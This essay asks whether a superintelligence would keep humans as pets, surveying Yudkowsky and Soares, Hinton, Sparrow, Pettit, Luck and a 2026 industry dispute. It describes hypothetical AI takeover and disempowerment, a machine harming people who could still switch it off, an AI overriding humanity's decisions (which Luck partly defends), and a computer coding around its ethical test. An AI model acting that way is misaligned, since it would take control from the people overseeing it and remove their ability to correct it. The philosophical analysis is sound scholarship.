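Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expect humans to lose their usefulness. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A Bucknell University course summary of the book gives two of their reasons for doubting that a superintelligence would need people. Machines could outproduce a person while using very little power, and they would rather run on automated infrastructure than on power stations whose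 human staff could switch them off. In economics, a weaker party can usually still gain by trading with a stronger one, but the gain may not cover the cost of staying alive, which was also Moravec's worry about humans in a free market with robots.

Some versions of the argument do not depend on human labour. *Living with AGI* imagines a machine keeping a few people as "biological insurance", presumably against a disaster that would disable electronics. *Epistle to the Successor*, addressed to a future AI, suggests that sparing humanity would show possible partners that it respects the property of others. This seems the best remaining version, because a machine might expect to meet rivals even after it had stopped needing engineers. As the *Epistle* admits, though, the argument is weaker the surer the machine is of its own dominance. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine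 Overlords* gives a more temporary reason, which is that the earliest superhuman machines will be expensive to run and so will have to earn money by serving people, "at least for a while".

### Nature, gratitude and curiosity

Wozniak's other reasons do not require humans to be useful. He thought machines would be "so smart by then that they'll know they have to keep nature". People have to keep at least some of nature because they breathe air and eat plants. A machine that runs on electricity has no such need, so it would have to value nature for its own sake. Intelligence alone does not supply that value, just as skill at chess does not give a program the goal of protecting forests.

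Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a real love of nature would be selective. They point out in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their book, that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out largely unnoticed. Many people would rid the world of malaria mosquitoes, or alter the wasps whose larvae eat their hosts alive. A conservation-minded machine might likewise keep humans but breed out their loneliness or their musicality.

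The remark about "gods originally" appeals to gratitude, as Moravec did when he called humans the robots' aged parents. The supplement's *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* replies that almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but very few species look after their parents. Humans do so for reasons that go back to long childhoods and to life in groups where grandparents helped raise children. Machines have no such history, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which praises looking after one's parents, and they could pick up some of that attitude. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to pick it up in a distorted form. In one of their examples, which is close to the retirement Moravec looked forward to, a machine stops people from having children and gives the last generation "a modestly comfortable environment" while it takes the rest of the universe.

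Musk hopes that curiosity would lead a superintelligence to keep humans. In April 2023, three months before he launched his AI company xAI, he said that a machine built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are "an interesting part of the universe". He repeated the argument in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a machine curious about the universe would also want to know where humanity was going. Moravec had expected similar curiosity, but about the machines' own origins, and thought a simulation might satisfy it.

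Unlike Wozniak's version, Musk's at least proposes an objective for engineers to build. But the objective is about truth, and people matter to it only as a source of truth. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could build minds far more interesting to study than human ones. If it cared about Earth's history, it could keep a record of where everyone's atoms had been. In the most plausible story they know of in which humans go on living, the machine sells such a record to distant aliens, who run copies of people in a kind of zoo.

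### Why a machine that wanted pets might not want people

These replies all share the same objection. Most objectives include nothing about humans, and a machine pursuing one of them will arrange matter and energy in whatever way best achieves it. That arrangement will hardly ever include free and healthy people, so the machine could kill people even if it did not dislike them.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of a superintelligence that loves symmetry. Humans are symmetrical, but it could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it insisted on keeping humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies wherever they took up the least room. Egg producers did much the same with chickens, breeding hens that laid faster and keeping them in whatever conditions gave the cheapest eggs.

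According to the Bucknell summary, the book also rejects the idea that machines would keep humans as pets. The symmetry argument explains why. A superintelligence that wanted companions would want whatever makes a good companion by its own standards, and people as they are would be at most a starting point. People wanted something friendlier than a wolf, and there are now hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a few hundred thousand wolves. Tyson's joke about breeding docile humans was on the right track, because today's people might have descendants who make excellent pets but have little in common with them.

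This is a strong argument against expecting humans to survive as a side effect of a machine's desire for truth, beauty or company. It does not apply to a machine that cares about humans directly, even slightly, and the best replies start with that possibility.

### How little it would cost

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could use all of the Sun's output would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough to make it do so.

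*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this with people discovering a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would want to save it from dying out if doing so were "trivially cheap and completely safe". The essay suggests that AI could pick up about that much concern for humans, either from the human writing it learns from or from partly successful attempts at alignment. Humanity would then survive but permanently lose control of its future.

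Yudkowsky had answered part of this in a 2024 essay arguing that superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight. He observed that Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just because it was as small a fraction of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. The example shows that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away, but it doesn't rule out giving for other reasons, and rich people do pay for nature reserves.

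The supplement *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers a harder case, in which a machine does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would go well, because the machine's other preferences would distort this small one and because the phrase can be read in many ways. The machine might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or steer their development to suit its own tastes. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

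This argument is persuasive against a happy future but weaker against the pet scenario, because several of the futures on the list are versions of that scenario. A machine that houses people in a small world and adjusts them to its liking is keeping them as pets, even if it treats them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares think even that outcome is unlikely, but they base this on a forecast of what training will produce, and we can't judge that forecast by how much sunlight a machine would give up to keep humans alive.

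The machine's own safety is a bigger problem for the octopus comparison than the resources it would need to spare humans. People who can still switch a machine off, or build a rival to it, are dangerous to it in a way that octopuses are not to us. A machine might be willing to spare humans once it was secure, but do them terrible harm before then.

Human Progress disputes the forecast about training, arguing that AI systems are themselves being domesticated because developers, customers and regulators choose which ones survive and mostly choose the friendly ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system will do once it has far more options. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, treats their argument as unproven. Nobody has yet trained a superintelligence, so the evidence on both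 sides comes from weaker systems that people can still correct.

### Dogs, chickens and wild mammals

Both sides also appeal to how humans treat animals. According to a 2018 market estimate, people kept about 470 million dogs and 370 million cats as pets worldwide. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. That is nearly a hundred for every pet dog or cat. In *What success looks like for animals*, jlmasterson puts the toll at "billions" every day, which is right only if it includes fish.

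Wild animals have mostly declined. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) that wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes in total, compared with 390 million for humans and 630 million for livestock. Wild mammals therefore make up between 5 and 6% of the combined weight, and most of that is in the sea. Pet and stray dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

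Anyone who expects to become a pet is therefore assuming that machines will treat humans the way humans treat dogs. Even a household's affection does little to protect an animal. HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* answered Wozniak with the story of Peg Leg, a sheep that the writer's girlfriend had loved as a child. Her father killed it and served it for dinner, and didn't tell her until years later.

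The figures are good evidence that power and intelligence do not by themselves lead to care for weaker creatures. But they are poor evidence about what machines will do, because people treat animals according to human motives. People farm chickens because they like eating them, and a machine does not eat, so it lacks that reason for cruelty. People dote on puppies because evolution gave social mammals strong feelings about small, helpless things. Those feelings are the main reason people keep pets, and a machine does not have them unless training happens to produce them.

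*The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* points out another difference, which is that people still have a chance to influence what machines will value before the machines become too powerful to stop, whereas animals had no such chance with humans.

### Hinton's mothers

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution made the mother care.

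The proposal reverses the roles in Moravec's family, making humans the children and machines the parents, a role that mammals and birds reliably perform. It also offers an answer to Minsky's worry about a computer that writes code to get around its ethical test. A mother who could edit her own mind would not normally delete her love for her child, because she does not want the child to come to harm. Hinton expected most caring machines to keep their instinct to care for the same reason.

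Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build a maternal instinct into a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to grateful machines applies here too, since training for maternal love might produce something that only resembles it, and a distorted instinct could be as persistent as a sound one. But Hinton treats care as an engineering problem that people must solve, whereas Wozniak in 2015 trusted clever machines to develop it on their own. Two months after the Las Vegas talk, both men signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

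## Whether a well-kept life would be acceptable

If Hinton's engineers succeed in making machines that care about people, they will have built a friendly AI, a superintelligence that is well disposed to humans and takes account of their interests. Wozniak was content to be the family pet of such a machine. Whether he was right to be content depends partly on what happens to pets, including those with good owners.

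### What good owners do to their pets

A much-loved dog spends most of its life behind a door or on a lead. It eats, goes out and meets other dogs when its owner decides. Somebody probably chose its parents, often for their looks. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads that vets deliver most litters by caesarean section, and such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Most American owners have their dogs and cats neutered, usually to prevent unwanted litters. When a pet is old and in pain, its owner decides when it dies. The law in most countries treats pets as property, so an owner can often ask a vet to kill a healthy animal too, though many vets refuse. American shelters kill several hundred thousand dogs and cats a year, many because nobody will adopt them.

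Most of this, apart from the bulldogs and the shelters, is ordinary responsible care. A machine that treated humans as a conscientious owner treats a dog would limit where they went, decide which of them had children, and end their lives when it judged that best. It might do all this out of real concern for them.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an arrangement is acceptable even for dogs. The legal scholar Gary Francione and Anna Charlton argued in 2016 that it isn't, though they lived with rescued dogs and plainly loved them. They objected that a pet depends on humans for everything that matters to it, for its whole life, however kindly it is treated. They would care for existing pets but breed no more, even if every future dog were guaranteed a loving home.

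The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane defends keeping pets. He argues that animals have a strong interest in avoiding suffering and staying alive, but that most have no interest in liberty for its own sake. In his view, liberty matters in itself only to a being that can form plans for its life, reflect on them and change them. Confining a dog therefore wrongs it if the confinement makes it miserable, but not if it still has a good life.

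Cochrane's defence of pet-keeping counts against keeping humans, because it depends on whether a being can direct its own life, and most adults can make and revise plans. They would still have that ability even if a superintelligence found their plans as simple as people find a dog's, though humans might lose it if their keeper bred it out of them.

### Why kindness might not be enough

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that a pet is unfree even if its owner gives it the run of the house. He is unsure whether superintelligence is coming, but he assumes for the sake of argument that Minsky's prediction might come true and asks what would be wrong with it if the machines were kind.

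Sparrow takes his answer from Philip Pettit, who revived republicanism, an old tradition in political philosophy that has nothing to do with the American party. Republicans in this sense think that being free means having no master. Pettit calls the opposite condition domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he says that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

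- it has the capacity to interfere,
- it can do so on an arbitrary basis,
- the interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Because the definition refers to a capacity, a master who never uses his power still dominates his slave. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies republican ideas to AI, explains that the master can control the slave without ever interfering, because the slave will probably act to suit his master if he expects him to step in otherwise.

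Pettit calls power arbitrary when those who hold it can use it as they please and nothing forces them to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Such power need not be random or spiteful. A tax inspector interferes with people all the time, but in a working democracy the law binds the inspector and voters can change the law, so taxation need not be domination. A dog's owner may interfere less than a tax inspector, but the owner's power is still arbitrary because the dog has no say in how it is used.

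Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only for people's good and its power therefore followed their interests. People would do well only for as long as it went on caring about them. On Pettit's view, people escape arbitrary power only if they can effectively contest a decision that they think fails to serve them.

A more modest AI might ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates, and carry out their wishes. Sparrow agrees that AI can often help people reach their own goals. But he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and if they are not convinced, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence mostly assume that people could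 not stop one, which is why they want it to be friendly. The AI would therefore consult people only as long as it chose to.

In some versions of friendly AI, the machine starts out wanting to serve humanity and never wants to change that, like the mother in Hinton's analogy, who would not edit away her love for her child. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but he distinguishes a machine that *will not* harm people from one that *cannot*. If a machine could "eat" people should it ever want to, he argues, they are still subject to its whims. They would keep their freedom only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against them.

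Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also wonders whether a machine incapable of certain desires would be a real agent, and warns that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own. The worry about agency is weak, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and they are still agents. The worry about fixed motives is much stronger, and it suggests that Sparrow has conceded too much. By Pettit's standard, people need some control over whatever has power over them, and they would have no more control over a machine with fixed motives than over one whose motives could change.

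Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, because none of them can harm another at will. If people usually read their relationships correctly, the test shows whether they are dominated as well as whether they feel dominated. Sparrow notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras would not be reassuring. People would have good reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. He expects many women and employees to recognise the situation.

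Sparrow concludes that worrying about how to make AI friendly is a distraction. If AI research really might produce a superintelligence, he writes, people should reconsider whether to do that research at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become AI's pet, but says people should see this prospect as "threat rather than promise".

Sparrow does not say what those circumstances would be, but extinction is the obvious candidate. If people were about to die out from a disease that only a superintelligence could cure, most of them would probably accept the cure even if it meant being kept as pets. Once he grants that, freedom has to be weighed against other goods, and it is harder to call friendliness a distraction. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, its friendliness may determine whether humans survive.

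### Three hundred years without interference

In a hypothetical country, people have lived well for three centuries alongside an AI that could overrule any of their decisions. They hold elections, start businesses, and sometimes marry badly or put up ugly buildings. The AI runs the hospitals and power stations and answers questions. It has never blocked a law or threatened anyone.

If freedom means not being interfered with, these people are free as long as the AI really leaves them alone. Philosophers call this kind of freedom negative liberty, after a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin. If the AI nudges them towards the choices it prefers, as Moravec expected his robot companies to do, it is interfering without their noticing.

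On Pettit's account they are not free, because the AI can interfere in choices that are theirs to make and only its own judgment restrains it. Three hundred years of restraint are excellent evidence about its character, but they do not give anyone control over the AI.

If these people had a switch that was certain to turn the AI off, they would be free on Pettit's account, or much closer to it, even if nobody ever touched the switch and the three centuries went exactly as before.

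Some philosophers think this shows that Pettit is measuring the wrong thing. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that one person's power over another reduces the other's freedom only to the extent that the holder is likely to use it. On their view, the slave who flatters his master is unfree because the master would probably punish him if he stopped. A power that its holder will certainly never use does not reduce anyone's freedom, so Carter and Kramer could call the people in the example free even without the switch.

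The example is a little unfair to Pettit, because it assumes that the AI will never interfere. The people living under it could not be sure of that, and they could not follow its thinking. Some of them would surely draft their laws with the AI's reaction in mind. The switch would be worth having even if they never used it, like a fire escape in a building that never burns. If they knew that the AI would never interfere, Pettit could complain only that they lived by its permission. That would bother some people a great deal and others hardly at all.

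The switch may also be less useful than it sounds, because people under a superintelligence might be unable to tell when to use it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A parliament, for example, can let a central bank set interest rates because it can judge the results and take the power back.

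Rost proposes six tests for any plan to give a machine authority: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. A superintelligent authority fails four of them. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting what the machine may decide and making the system more robust. But they could not fix domination or the problem of a ruler whose reasons citizens cannot understand, which Rost says call for new political theory. This supports Sparrow's claim that kindness would not remove the domination, but it also means nobody has yet worked out what freedom would require under such a ruler.

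### Whether some domination is acceptable

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck of Charles Sturt University in Australia replies to Sparrow. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this would always be bad.

He first shows why the argument matters by comparing superintelligence to air travel. People board planes knowing that a few crash, because the best and usual outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were instead a hijacking in which everyone got off safely after a few traumatic days, and the worst were still a crash, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Likewise, if life as a pet is the best that people can expect from superintelligence, and that life is bad, they can refuse it without knowing the odds. If that life is good, they still need to know how likely the worst outcome is.

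As Luck notes, the comparison assumes the other options are no worse. It also relies on Minsky's "if we're lucky" to show that pethood is the best case. Many people building AI hope for a better outcome, in which humans stay in charge.

Luck then tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the AI. Sparrow argues that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, including a friendly superintelligence. But God could also overrule anyone, for reasons that nobody else controls, and nobody could overthrow God or face God as an equal. Luck's comparison requires only a being at least as powerful, knowing and good as the AI, not the God of any particular religion, and this being might never intervene. If Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that no such being exists, so anyone who hopes that one does must reject part of the argument. Luck adds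 that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state without domination.

Some people would accept that conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. The two cases also differ in an important way, because the God in Luck's argument is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and find a way to check that it was. So someone could consistently welcome God and refuse the machine.

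Luck's own solution is to deny that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures that begin alike. Humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, sinks into extreme decadence, and becomes so afraid of losing its luxuries that it decides to attack any alien civilization that has, or might soon have, a superintelligence of its own. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity and humans do not get what they want.

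He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom. They would have as much freedom as possible, but a ruler could still override them when that was the right thing to do. The ruler would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the good done by interfering would not justify the loss of freedom.

Parents are also Luck's everyday example of acceptable domination. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' arbitrary power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy. Parents should therefore dominate their children as little as they can while still bringing them up properly. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

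The two futures show that it can be good for someone to be able to stop humanity, but not that this power should be beyond anyone's control. An alliance of civilizations could stop the attack just as well and still answer to its members. The example also concerns an atrocity against others, so it justifies something like a police force. A dog's owner decides when the dog eats and whether it has puppies, and an AI that wanted people to be as free as possible would presumably refuse that kind of power. Luck defends a ruler much less like a pet owner than the title of Sparrow's paper suggests.

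Parenthood also differs from pet-keeping because parents normally raise children to become independent, whereas a pet never becomes independent. Relatives, teachers and courts keep some watch on parents, but there might be nobody able to oversee a superintelligence.

Luck says that he does not feel "particularly confident" that a real AI would be the right kind of agent for the role, and that developing one "may well be very bad". He and Sparrow disagree about whether people should welcome a perfect ruler, but neither expects engineers to produce one reliably.

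In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, a two-page reply to Luck, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach "highly problematic" if people grasp how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. Ignorance is a serious problem for his view because Luck's good ruler differs from a bad one only in interfering for the right reasons, and people who did not understand the machine could not tell what its reasons were.

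### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began publicly arguing about much the same question. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity "will — and in many cases should — safely hand over authority" to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Mills added that Musk had recently repeated his line about pet Labradors.

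Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

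Pettit's account gives that distinction some support, since a self-driving car dominates nobody as long as the public can still take it off the road. The distinction would be harder to maintain if people handed over so many tasks that they could no longer realistically take them back, the danger *Life* described in 1970.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further than the slogans about control from OpenAI's rivals. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is close to Sparrow's objection to friendly AI, but Sparrow thought it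 was a reason to reconsider AI research altogether, whereas OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".
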